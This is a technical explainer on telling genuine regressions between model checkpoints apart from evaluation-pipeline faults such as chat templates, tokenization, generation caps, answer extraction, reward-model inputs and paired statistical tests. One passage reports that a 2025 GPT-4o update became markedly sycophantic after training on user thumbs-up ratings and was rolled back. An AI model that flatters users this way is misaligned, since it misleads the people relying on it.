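# Checking for pipeline faults when comparing model checkpoints: reward-model inputs, prompt templates, tokenization and rater context

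## What a checkpoint comparison measures and what can distort it

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. To compare two checkpoints, a team gives both the same test and compares their scores. The result helps the team choose between training settings, judge whether new data helped, or decide whether an update is fit to release. The candidates often have different strengths. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the makers of the open model Olmo 3 preferred a final checkpoint with better math, coding and reasoning scores to candidates that did best on chat benchmarks.

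Researchers also call the model under test a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Lambert defines it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt, with the weights as its parameters. A policy change is therefore a change in the weights, which a checkpoint comparison should detect. But the reported score also depends on a pipeline made up of the prompt, the tokenizer, the serving software, the scorer and sometimes human raters. If the pipeline differs between two runs, the score can change even when the policy hasn't. A pipeline confound is a pipeline difference that someone mistakes for a policy change.

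People outside the company that trained a model may not know which checkpoint they are testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a provider can redirect an API model name, which other programs use to call a hosted model, to an updated version. An outsider who tests a model twice under the same name may therefore be comparing two checkpoints without knowing it.

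### The usual yardsticks

The simplest measure is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. It suits mathematics, programming and factual recall. It is little use for judging the tone of an apology letter, so teams often have another model score responses to tasks like that.

That other model may be a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to give each response a number. In the common design that Lambert describes, the training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. If the reward model gives the two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

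σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A reward score has no natural zero, and a fall in average reward between checkpoints is hard to interpret unless the same reward model received the same kind of input both times.

A judge, which does a similar job, is a language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. It needs no special training, but its standards depend on the wording of the prompt.

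Human preference rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which human raters prefer the new checkpoint's response to the old one's. Companies combine this measure with others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a review in which a candidate model goes through benchmark-style evaluations and hands-on testing by experts, then a trial with a small number of users that includes side-by-side preferences.

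As a running example, suppose an old checkpoint answered 700 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly (70%) and a new checkpoint answered 640 (64%). The team also updated the pipeline between the two runs. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain the six-point drop, since Lambert reports standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points for most post-training evaluations of reasoning models when the setup stays constant. The weights, the pipeline or both may be responsible, and only further runs can distinguish these possibilities.

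### One question on its way to a score

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. They write the score of a model m as a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one inside it:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, P builds the prompt, I runs the model, E extracts and scores the answer, and A combines the results. The weights enter this expression in only one place, and a change in any other part can also change S.

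Suppose one of the 1,000 questions asks how many pens are in seven boxes of twelve. The evaluation program first puts the question into a list of messages, each with a role. The "system" role is for standing instructions, "user" is for the question, and "assistant" is for the model's replies. At this step, somebody may have reworded the instruction or added a system message. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, found that four public programs for the same science test, GPQA-Diamond, used different prompts and settings. Such choices can have a modest effect. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and these differences were not statistically significant on a test of only 198 questions.

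A small program called the chat template turns a list of messages into the rendered prompt, a single string that the model can read. *DUET* (2026), a paper on training models against automatically checkable answers, sends every question as one user message with no system message, but the rendered prompt differs between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. The Qwen3 template puts a turn-opening marker and the word "user" before the question, closes the turn, and opens an assistant turn for the reply. The Llama 3.2 template starts with an extra marker for the beginning of the text and encloses each role name in its own pair of markers. Revising a template can cause the same kind of difference between two checkpoints of one model.

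Next, the tokenizer cuts the rendered prompt into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with an integer. The model receives only these token IDs. Some stand for special tokens, which are reserved for marking the start or end of a text or turn. If the template and the tokenizer each add a start marker, the model receives two.

Then an inference engine, the software that loads and runs the model, generates the response token by token. It stops at an end marker, at a stop sequence the evaluator has chosen, or at the generation cap, the maximum number of new tokens per response. The cap alone can determine the result. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested one checkpoint, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 grade-school math problems. It scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens, which cut off every response, and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024.

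Even when a response is complete, the scorer can miss the answer in it. The math scorer in *DUET* compares the last boxed expression with the correct value. If that value is 84, a response that ends "so there are 84 pens", with no box, gets no credit. Verma measured this effect by rescoring frozen outputs, which are stored responses, without generating new ones. Three plausible extraction rules gave the same text scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

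A reward model normally takes both the prompt and the response as input, so a change to the prompt can change the score of an identical response. A judge model also takes grading instructions as input. The rater context is everything human raters see besides the response, such as earlier turns and the task guidelines.

An aggregate score can depend on how the benchmark treats answers that the scorer cannot parse. On one task in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, the scorer could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The benchmark drops unparsed responses from the denominator, so Gemma-4's score was 100%. It would have been 0.2% if those responses had been counted as wrong.

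### How a fault imitates a regression

Some faults lower all scores about equally. *Who Drifted* (2026) deliberately introduces one by making the grading prompt harsher while keeping the same judge model and 0-to-4 scale. Under the new prompt, the judge must reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. If a team adopts such a prompt between two runs, the later checkpoint looks worse regardless of its quality. The old checkpoint's responses would also score lower under the new prompt, so this kind of fault is comparatively easy to expose by rescoring them.

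Other faults ruin only some of the items. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models returned error messages or empty responses for part of a test, and these counted as failures. In the running case, a fault that spoiled 86 questions at random would be enough to lower a checkpoint's score from 70% to about 64% with no change in its weights, because the checkpoint would otherwise have answered about 60 of them correctly. The damage is harder to recognize when the affected items are not random. If only the longest questions fail, the result resembles a loss of skill with long texts.

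The most misleading faults hurt one checkpoint more than the other. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, one benchmark was set to stop generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its output ended before it gave an answer. Removing the stop rule, allowing enough output for the reasoning and removing the reasoning before scoring raised the model's score by 85.9 points. None of the other nine models had this problem. Another benchmark allowed five output tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a minimum of 16. Every request therefore failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because letters in the error messages happened to match the correct answers. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

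Running the old checkpoint through the new pipeline to see whether its score holds can miss some of these faults. The check reveals a fault that affects both checkpoints, but it may not reveal one that affects only the new checkpoint. The old checkpoint scores 70% again, and the team wrongly blames the new weights. There is also no standard correction to subtract, because the size of the error can vary widely between models. Verma scored multiple-choice questions in two ways, by reading the letter from a generated answer and by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters after a chat template. The gap between the methods was 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model.

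Pipeline faults are also likely to affect the newer model more often. Epoch AI found that hosting companies were noticeably worse at serving a newer model than established ones. Like most of the cases above, that evidence comes from comparing unrelated models. Successive checkpoints of one model usually share a template and a tokenizer, so large effects on only one checkpoint are probably rarer. They become likely when the new checkpoint's output takes a different form, for instance when it reasons at length before answering.

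*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) reports a repeated test of 421 programming problems on a Qwen model and two checkpoints trained further from it. The share of invalid Python barely changed for the original model, from 0.39% to 0.40%, but rose from 0.42% to 63.04% and 66.90% for the two trained checkpoints. The original model's stable result makes a fault affecting every model less likely, but the trained checkpoints may still have been loaded incorrectly. Fetanat never found the cause, because records of the earlier model files and serving setup were missing. A judge's score would have given little sign of the problem. For the worse checkpoint, it fell from 96.67% to 93.95% on a measure that counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts any one of 32 attempts.

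A mismatch can arise even when nobody has changed the pipeline. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found more formatting mistakes in the code from June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) attributes this to the June version adding text that was not code, when the test checked whether the output would run directly. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a change in behavior but no evidence of lost capability. Their explanation is persuasive for the code task, although a user who fed the output straight into another program would still have been worse off.

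### Evaluation faults, training faults and what counts as the model

The faults described so far occur in the evaluation path, where they distort the score without changing the weights. The same fault in the training path changes the weights. Suppose a chat template omits the marker that closes the user's turn. During evaluation, the checkpoint receives malformed prompts and may score badly, but its score recovers once someone repairs the template. During training, the model learns from thousands of malformed examples. If it then does worse under a correct evaluation, the regression is real, and the remedy is to retrain or return to an earlier checkpoint.

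Small inconsistencies in training data can make a model worse. Lambert gives the example of two popular math datasets, one that puts the final answer in a box and one that writes it after a set phrase. Training on both can produce a worse model than training on either alone. Lambert also observes that badly broken training setups often lower scores by 10 to 20 points on tests where scores normally barely change. A sudden large drop on a stable test is therefore good evidence of a fault, but the fault may be in either path.

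Scoring faults can also affect either the measurement or the model itself. A reward model that receives the wrong input during evaluation produces a wrong score; during reinforcement learning, it changes which responses the training reinforces. Even a reward signal that works as intended can shift the policy. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained with an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The model became markedly more sycophantic, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Offline evaluations had generally looked good and trial users had liked the update, so steady scores do not rule out a real regression either.

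Whether a fault counts as a regression also depends on what people mean by "the model". A training team deciding whether to keep a new dataset needs to know about the weights, while a user experiences the weights and the surrounding software together. When an upgrade of Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of Claude Opus 4.1 for some requests in August 2025, the developer Simon Willison called it "a genuine model degradation", which it was from the user's side. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces later complaints to changes in the company's products while the underlying API was unaffected. A bad system prompt is a confound that a training team needs to remove, but it may be the regression that the product team is looking for.

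Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It recommends using a standardized scaffold, the software that operates the agent, to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out how much the best systems can do. On a coding benchmark, switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

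## Separating the checkpoint from the pipeline with reruns and rescoring

In the running example, the new checkpoint scored 64% in an updated pipeline, while the old checkpoint scored 70% in the previous one. To find out how much of the drop comes from the weights, the team can compare the records of the two runs, run one checkpoint twice, rescore the stored responses from both runs with one scorer, and run both checkpoints through both pipelines. Each step generally takes more resources than the one before. Rescoring with a simple program can take fewer resources than a rerun, so a team may reasonably do it earlier, but it will still need the rerun to judge whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would explain.

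### Comparing the run records

A run record stores every setting used to produce a score. Comparing two records takes minutes. If the new run used a different prompt file or a lower generation cap, that difference may explain the change in score, although a setting can differ without affecting it.

Matching records are weaker evidence than they seem because they cover only what somebody thought to store. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks, 72 in all, against the documentation and the released code. The documentation left 36 undefined, and for another eight it conflicted with the released material on what should run. No benchmark documented its stop sequences.

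The paper for the CyberMetric benchmark specifies sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the released script sets no temperature, so the software uses its defaults. These in effect made the model Primus-Merged always choose the most probable token, and it scored 17.2% that way. With sampling close to the published settings, it scored 57.2%. An auditor should therefore compare the values that the programs logged as they ran, because a configuration file or a paper may list settings that were not used.

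### Rerunning one checkpoint unchanged

In a same-checkpoint rerun, the team runs the same checkpoint twice through an unchanged pipeline. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the two scores will differ a little. The difference shows how much the score can vary when the weights stay the same. A rerun can also expose an unstable pipeline, such as a server that fails on some days. Rerunning both checkpoints is worthwhile if the budget allows. In Fetanat's repeated test, rerunning only the original model would have missed the jump in invalid code from the two trained checkpoints.

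Two average scores are a poor guide to the noise, since they may be close by luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends using the results for individual questions instead. On a test with right and wrong answers, if a share f of the n questions changes outcome between two identical runs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(f/n). With 40 changes in 1,000 questions, that is about 0.6 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 1.2 points between identical runs would be unusual.

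Noise turns right answers wrong about as often as it turns wrong answers right. When Verma raised the generation cap for one checkpoint from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, seven of 1,319 final answers changed, and only one of those changes affected correctness. Raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens on a subset of 512 questions turned 197 wrong answers right and no right answers wrong. If a supposedly unchanged rerun also shifts answers almost entirely in one direction, something in the pipeline has probably changed.

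In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to make two runs agree, because this changes the behavior under test. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right varies uniformly across questions from 1/3 to 1. It scores 67% on average with ordinary sampling. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer and scores 75%. A team that switched to temperature zero between evaluating two such checkpoints would add eight points to the second score through the pipeline alone.

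A rerun can't reveal a fault that is present in both runs. A broken chat template may give the same low score twice, and the close agreement between runs can make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

It also misses one kind of noise. Wang divides the total variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance

A rerun repeats the same questions, so it measures only prediction variance, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. It doesn't measure data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have suited the model better or worse. For example, if two models never change their answers between runs and score 50 and 52 out of 100, reruns would show no noise, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

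Prediction variance is enough to tell whether a pipeline update changed the score on these 1,000 questions. Concluding that the new checkpoint is worse at mathematics also requires accounting for variance from the choice of questions.

### The error on a difference

Both checkpoints answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, which removes much of this shared difficulty from the uncertainty. If dᵢ is the new checkpoint's score on question i minus the old checkpoint's, and d̄ is the average of these differences, the paired standard error is

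SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

When every answer is right or wrong, each dᵢ is −1, 0 or +1, and the formula reduces to about √[(c − d̄²)/n], where c is the share of questions whose outcome changed.

Suppose 80 of the 1,000 questions (8%) in the running example changed outcome, 70 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, which makes the six-point drop. The paired standard error is √[(0.08 − 0.06²)/1,000], or about 0.9 points. Treating the runs as independent gives √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.36)/1,000], or about 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −7.7 to −4.3 points with pairing and from −10.1 to −1.9 without it.

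A six-point drop is large enough to detect with either method. Pairing matters more when the gap is small. With the same 8% of changes, a two-point drop would be statistically significant in a paired analysis but well within the noise in an unpaired one. But neither method identifies the cause, since a broken prompt can also produce a highly significant difference.

The 8% figure may be optimistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, this means that roughly 21% of questions change outcome and the standard error is 1.4 points. Successive checkpoints of one model probably agree more often than unrelated models do, but the team should count the changes instead of assuming a figure.

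If the standard error is too large, the team can collect several answers to each question and average them. This reduces only the prediction variance, but that is often the larger part of the total variance. Wang reanalyzed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. With one answer per task, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This result supports a conclusion about the two training runs, but not about any single checkpoint.

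These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages, so a model that misreads a passage may lose several points at once. Miller found that allowing for such groups raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. A team should use the paired version of this correction on any benchmark with grouped questions.

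### Rescoring the frozen outputs

The next procedure is to score the frozen outputs from both runs with the same scorer. Suppose the old checkpoint's responses, which originally scored 70%, score 67% under the new scorer. Three points of the six-point drop come from the scorer. The other three come from the weights or an earlier part of the pipeline, such as the prompt or the serving software. If the old responses had still scored 70%, the change of scorer would not explain the drop.

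The attraction of this method is that the text is identical, so any movement must come from the scorer. Verma's three scores for one set of Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 math problems came from these rules:

| Rule for finding the answer | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a set marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number near a phrase such as "answer is" or after a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

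The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The second missed answers that did not come directly after the marker. The first rule did best on these responses, but it could fail on others. For the question about seven boxes of twelve pens, it would mark "There are 84 pens in the 7 boxes" wrong, because the last number is 7. If a new checkpoint started to phrase its answers this way, it would seem worse at arithmetic when only its phrasing had changed.

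Using one scorer for both checkpoints is therefore necessary but not always enough. Berriche and colleagues rescored stored responses to RedSage-Bench with the benchmark's own matching rules. One rule accepts only the correct answer by itself, while another accepts any response that begins with the correct answer. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both, but Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under the first and 80.0% under the second, because it often gave the right letter and then kept writing. The gap was therefore about 90 points under the first rule and 11 under the second. A sensible precaution is to apply two plausible rules and read the responses they score differently. A reward model, a judge or human raters can also rescore frozen outputs, although their scores depend on what else they are shown.

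Rescoring cannot recover an answer that the model never gave. CyberMetric's prompt ends with a sample answer in which the letter X stands for the model's choice. Gemma-4 often copied the X instead of choosing an option, and scored 4.0%. Berriche and colleagues found that no extraction rule could fix this because the stored text contained no answers. Gemma-4 scored 95.2% after they corrected the prompt and standardized the rest of the pipeline.

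### Generation and extraction in the cybersecurity audit

The same audit has the most detailed evidence on how much rescoring can miss. Berriche and colleagues tested their ten models on 48,662 questions from the eight benchmarks, using both each benchmark's original pipeline and a standardized one. Between the two, nine models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. To find out why, they separated the effect of generating new responses from that of extracting and scoring answers differently.

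They first applied one fixed text-matching rule to the responses from both pipelines. Any change in the ranking at this step came from the prompts and generation settings. They then kept the standardized responses and replaced the matching rule with a judge, so only the way the responses were read changed. For each step they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the models stay in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when the order reverses.

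| Benchmark | New responses, same rule | Same responses, judge instead of rule |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Generation caused more reordering than extraction on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, generation caused nearly all the reordering, so an auditor who only rescored stored responses would have found almost nothing wrong with the ranking. Extraction mattered more on SECURE, so neither rescoring stored responses nor rerunning generation can replace the other.

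GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, so Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade 437,508 stored responses from nine of the models, including GPT-5.4. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score differed by more than 0.22 points. The judges could still share mistakes, but human annotators also found the GPT-5.4 judge correct on 113 of 120 cases chosen for their difficulty.

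The correlations are a limited guide to checkpoint comparisons because they would not reveal a fault that lowered every model's score equally, and ten models are few for estimating a correlation. The audit also did not repeat the generation runs, so it did not measure prediction noise directly. The CTI-Bench row needs extra caution because the fixed rule's ranking had a correlation of only 0.53 with that benchmark's original ranking, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 on the other benchmarks.

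The analysis also leaves out one combination, the original responses scored by the judge. Changing the scorer before the responses might have attributed different shares of the reordering to each. A comparison of two checkpoints and two pipelines has the same problem unless the team runs all four combinations.

### The crossed comparison

In a crossed comparison, the team runs both checkpoints through both the old and the new pipeline. The original comparison has already supplied two of the four scores, so this takes two more full runs. Suppose they give the following results, in percent:

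| | Old pipeline | New pipeline | Change from pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| New checkpoint | 71 | 64 | −7 |
| Change from checkpoint | +1 | −1 | |

The team originally saw only the 70 and the 64. There are two ways to split this six-point drop between the checkpoint and the pipeline. Changing the checkpoint first takes the score from 70 to 71, and changing the pipeline then takes it to 64, so the checkpoint contributes +1 and the pipeline −7. Changing the pipeline first takes the score from 70 to 65, and changing the checkpoint then takes it to 64, so the checkpoint contributes −1 and the pipeline −5.

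Both calculations are correct. They differ because the effect of the new weights depends on the pipeline, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the checkpoint's effect in the new pipeline minus its effect in the old one:

(64 − 65) − (71 − 70) = −2

The pipeline update lowered the new checkpoint's score by two points more than it lowered the old one's. If this interaction were zero, both ways of calculating the checkpoint's effect would give the same result, and the team could report a single figure for it.

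When the checkpoint and pipeline interact, the verdict depends on which pipeline measures what the team cares about. If the new pipeline corrects a known fault and matches the way people will use the model, the relevant checkpoint effect is −1. If the new pipeline cuts off long responses and the new checkpoint writes longer ones, the relevant effect is +1, and the team should repair the pipeline. Averaging the two routes gives a pipeline effect of −6 and a checkpoint effect of zero, which is not the checkpoint effect in either pipeline. The best place to look for the cause is among the questions that the new checkpoint answers correctly in the old pipeline and incorrectly in the new one.

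Before interpreting a two-point interaction, the team should check that it is larger than noise alone would plausibly produce. If 8% of questions change outcome in each comparison, the checkpoint effects of +1 and −1 each have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so neither is distinguishable from zero. The interaction has a standard error of about 1.3 points if the errors in the two checkpoint comparisons are unrelated. The team can estimate this standard error better by calculating the interaction for each question and applying the paired formula to the results. Either way, the team can be confident that the pipeline update lowered the scores by about five to seven points. Any effect of the change in weights was too small for this test to detect.

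A larger test could settle the matter, but it would need many questions. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 6,300 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference, if 8% of the questions change outcome. Collecting several answers per question would lower that number if much of the change is random.

In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. They tested each model after 50 billion and 100 billion tokens of training on MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems. They ran both checkpoints with two prompt formats, one using the benchmark's usual begin and end markers and the other using an ordinary code block. For the nine-billion-parameter model, the later checkpoint scored 1.8 points higher in the usual format (50.2% to 52.0%) and 1.2 points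 lower in the code block (52.2% to 51.0%). The two-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, losing 1.0 points in the usual format and gaining 1.6 in the code block.

A team using only one format would therefore have reached a different conclusion from a team using the other. But the differences are small, only nine and six problems for the larger model. On MBPP+, a related set of 378 problems with stricter tests, the pattern for that model reversed. The later checkpoint lost 1.6 points in the usual format and gained 1.6 in the code block. An interaction that changes sign between two such similar tests is probably noise, and Xue and colleagues judged that the format left the models' relative standing broadly unchanged.

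The interaction was less troublesome for their smallest model. Its later checkpoint scored higher on MBPP in both formats, by 0.6 points in one and 5.6 in the other. The format affected the apparent size of the improvement but not its direction, so a team could still choose the later checkpoint with some confidence, at least for this kind of task.

A crossed comparison cannot detect a fault that both pipelines share. If both have a stop rule like the one that kept Qwen3.6 from answering, a new checkpoint that reasons before answering will score badly in both, and the loss will wrongly appear to come from its weights. The comparison also changes the whole pipeline at once, so finding which setting caused the five-to-seven-point drop requires further runs that change one setting at a time, and the settings may also interact.

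### When the old pipeline no longer exists

Teams often discover a regression after they have replaced the old software. If they still have the old weights, they can run the old checkpoint through the new pipeline. In the example, the old checkpoint then scores 65% and the new one 64%. This comparison is fair under current conditions and is often enough for a release decision. It does not reveal the interaction, so the team should also check whether an unusual number of the new checkpoint's responses are empty, cut off or impossible to score.

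The old checkpoint's frozen outputs scored 70% originally and 67% under the new scorer, while fresh responses from the same checkpoint in the new pipeline scored 65%. The new pipeline therefore lowered the old checkpoint's score by five points, three from scoring and two from generation. The team can learn this without restoring any of the old software.

Another option is to rebuild the old pipeline from its run record. The rebuilt pipeline should reproduce the old checkpoint's original result, preferably question by question and not just on average. If far more outcomes change than in a same-checkpoint rerun, the reconstruction is not close enough.

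A published score is a poor substitute for rerunning the model. Xue and colleagues tested four other published models in their own pipeline and compared 18 results with the developers' reported figures. The median difference was about two points, which is small enough for a broad comparison but larger than many differences between checkpoints. Two results differed by about 13 points. Dream-7B, for example, scored 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval, against a published 57.9%. Xue and colleagues attribute both gaps to differences in how responses were generated or then processed.

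If the old weights are gone too, perhaps because a provider has retired a hosted model, only the frozen outputs remain. Rescoring them can reveal a change in the scorer, but it can't distinguish the effect of the weights from that of the prompt, the tokenizer or the serving software. If the team kept only the old score, it should report the cause of the drop as unknown and treat the 64% as the first measurement in a new series.

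## Checking the prompt each checkpoint receives

In the running example, the old checkpoint lost five points in the new pipeline, two of them from generation. The prompt is a sensible place to start looking for the cause of those two, because a team can compare prompts without running a model.

The team should compare the rendered prompts, because two runs that start from the same list of messages can still give the model different text. The chat template adds its own text, and other software can alter the messages before they reach the template.

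### How a template builds the rendered prompt

Most chat templates are short programs in Jinja, a language for filling in text. After marking off each message, as in the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 prompts described earlier, the program usually opens an assistant turn and leaves it unfinished, so that the next token the model generates starts its reply. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to building language models, points out that without this opening the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

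If a conversation contains only the user message "How many pens are in seven boxes of twelve?", the templates of two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models turn it into different prompts. The differences below come from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025).

| Order in the prompt | Qwen2.5 template | Qwen3 template, reasoning turned off |
|---|---|---|
| First | A system turn: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | Nothing |
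| Second | A user turn with the question | The same user turn |
| Third | A marker that opens the assistant's turn | The same marker |
| Fourth | Nothing | An empty reasoning block, after which the model answers directly |

Nobody typed the system message or the empty block, so a comparison of the two message lists would find no difference.

### What tends to change between runs

Any part of the rendered prompt can drift, but some parts do so more easily than others:

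- Role markers. A checkpoint learns one set during training, and another model's set is no substitute, however sensible it looks to a person. Raschka's list of symptoms includes replies that echo the user, leak markers or run on into another turn.
- The default system prompt. Templates may add one, drop one or reword it. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, added a few instructions to the system prompt of BFCL, a test of how well models call software tools. For Qwen3-4B, the gain on multi-turn tasks was at least comparable to what teams usually credit to reinforcement learning.
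- Whitespace before the answer. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, a guide to a widely used evaluation program, the program normally puts a space between the question and the answer but removes it when the chat template is on. A space can also change the token IDs.
- The layout of few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the real question. With the chat template on, the same program presents each example as an earlier exchange between user and assistant. A separate setting puts them all in one message.
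- Tool definitions. Qwen's template lists the available tools in the system turn and returns each tool's result as a special user message, as Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains. Older templates sometimes encoded a tool's arguments twice, which left stray escape characters in the prompt.
- Reasoning settings. A template may contain a switch that turns reasoning on or off, or software elsewhere may pass on an effort level. Epoch AI found one hosting route that lost the effort level, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance.

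Small changes to few-shot examples have produced some of the largest recorded effects. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Scores ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, with the original order scoring lowest. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between examples. They tested 30 characters, and for each of three open models, the best and worst MMLU scores differed by 18.3 to 29.4 points.

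These ranges overstate what one accidental edit is likely to do, because they compare the best of many variants with the worst. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with the best character and 33.0% with the worst, but it averaged 69.3% over all 30, so most of the characters did little harm. The models Su and colleagues tested also date from 2024.

The layout of a conversation can also affect scores. Some evaluation programs put the entire history, including tool results, into one user message instead of separate turns. Liu and colleagues found that three Qwen models scored about six to eight points higher on multi-turn BFCL tasks when the history was split into separate turns, although both versions contained the same information.

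### Reasoning that disappears from the history

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. Keeping all of it would use many tokens in long conversations, so some templates delete the older parts. Qwen3's template finds the latest user message that isn't a tool result, keeps the reasoning in assistant messages after it, and removes all earlier reasoning.

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program. The model reasons, runs a test, reads the result and reasons again. The template keeps all this reasoning, because a tool result doesn't count as a new user message. If the user then asks for a second fix, the next prompt contains the model's earlier replies and commands, but not its reasoning.

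The rule causes trouble when software inserts user messages in the middle of a task. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* gives the example of Terminus-2, an agent scaffold that returns terminal output in the user role. Other scaffolds use that role to report that they couldn't parse a command. Each such message moves the cutoff forward and deletes reasoning that the model may still need. A new checkpoint that makes more formatting mistakes than the old one receives more error messages and so loses more of its reasoning, which could turn a small weakness into a large drop in its score.

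Estimates of how much removing earlier reasoning lowers scores vary widely. MiniMax (2025) reported that its M2 model scored 87 with earlier reasoning and 64 without it on Tau², a benchmark for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were much closer, at 69.4 and 67.2. MiniMax published these figures while recommending its own API, but Liu and colleagues also found that keeping earlier reasoning helped, raising the scores of two Qwen3 models on BFCL by about three to five points.

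Earlier reasoning may matter less if the model reasons again at every step. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave Qwen3-8B a task in which it had to work out which files were locked before moving any. In eight-turn episodes, keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered the rate of forbidden commands by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In 16-turn episodes, the rate was 1.7% when the prompt kept both earlier replies and reasoning, and 4.8% when it kept only the replies, as the default template does. A short test can therefore miss a fault that affects longer sessions.

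Keeping reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt can also worsen results. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), it lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average result on three of four dialogue tasks and raised it on the fourth. The paper also notes that Qwen3.8-Flash can keep earlier reasoning in ordinary conversation, while DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps it only when tools are in use. Because models differ in this way, an auditor should check the second and later prompts of a conversation, since the first prompt has no earlier reasoning to keep or drop.

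### Comparing the prompts byte by byte

To start the audit, the team logs the rendered prompts for a sample of questions from each run, immediately before tokenization. The sample should include the main question types, a conversation with several turns and, if the test uses tools, a tool call. The software that served the run should do the logging, because a separate script may render the same messages differently.

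The team then compares the two versions of each prompt byte by byte. Raschka recommends printing whitespace as visible codes, since an extra line break is otherwise easy to miss. The team should identify every difference, though some are harmless, such as today's date in a system prompt.

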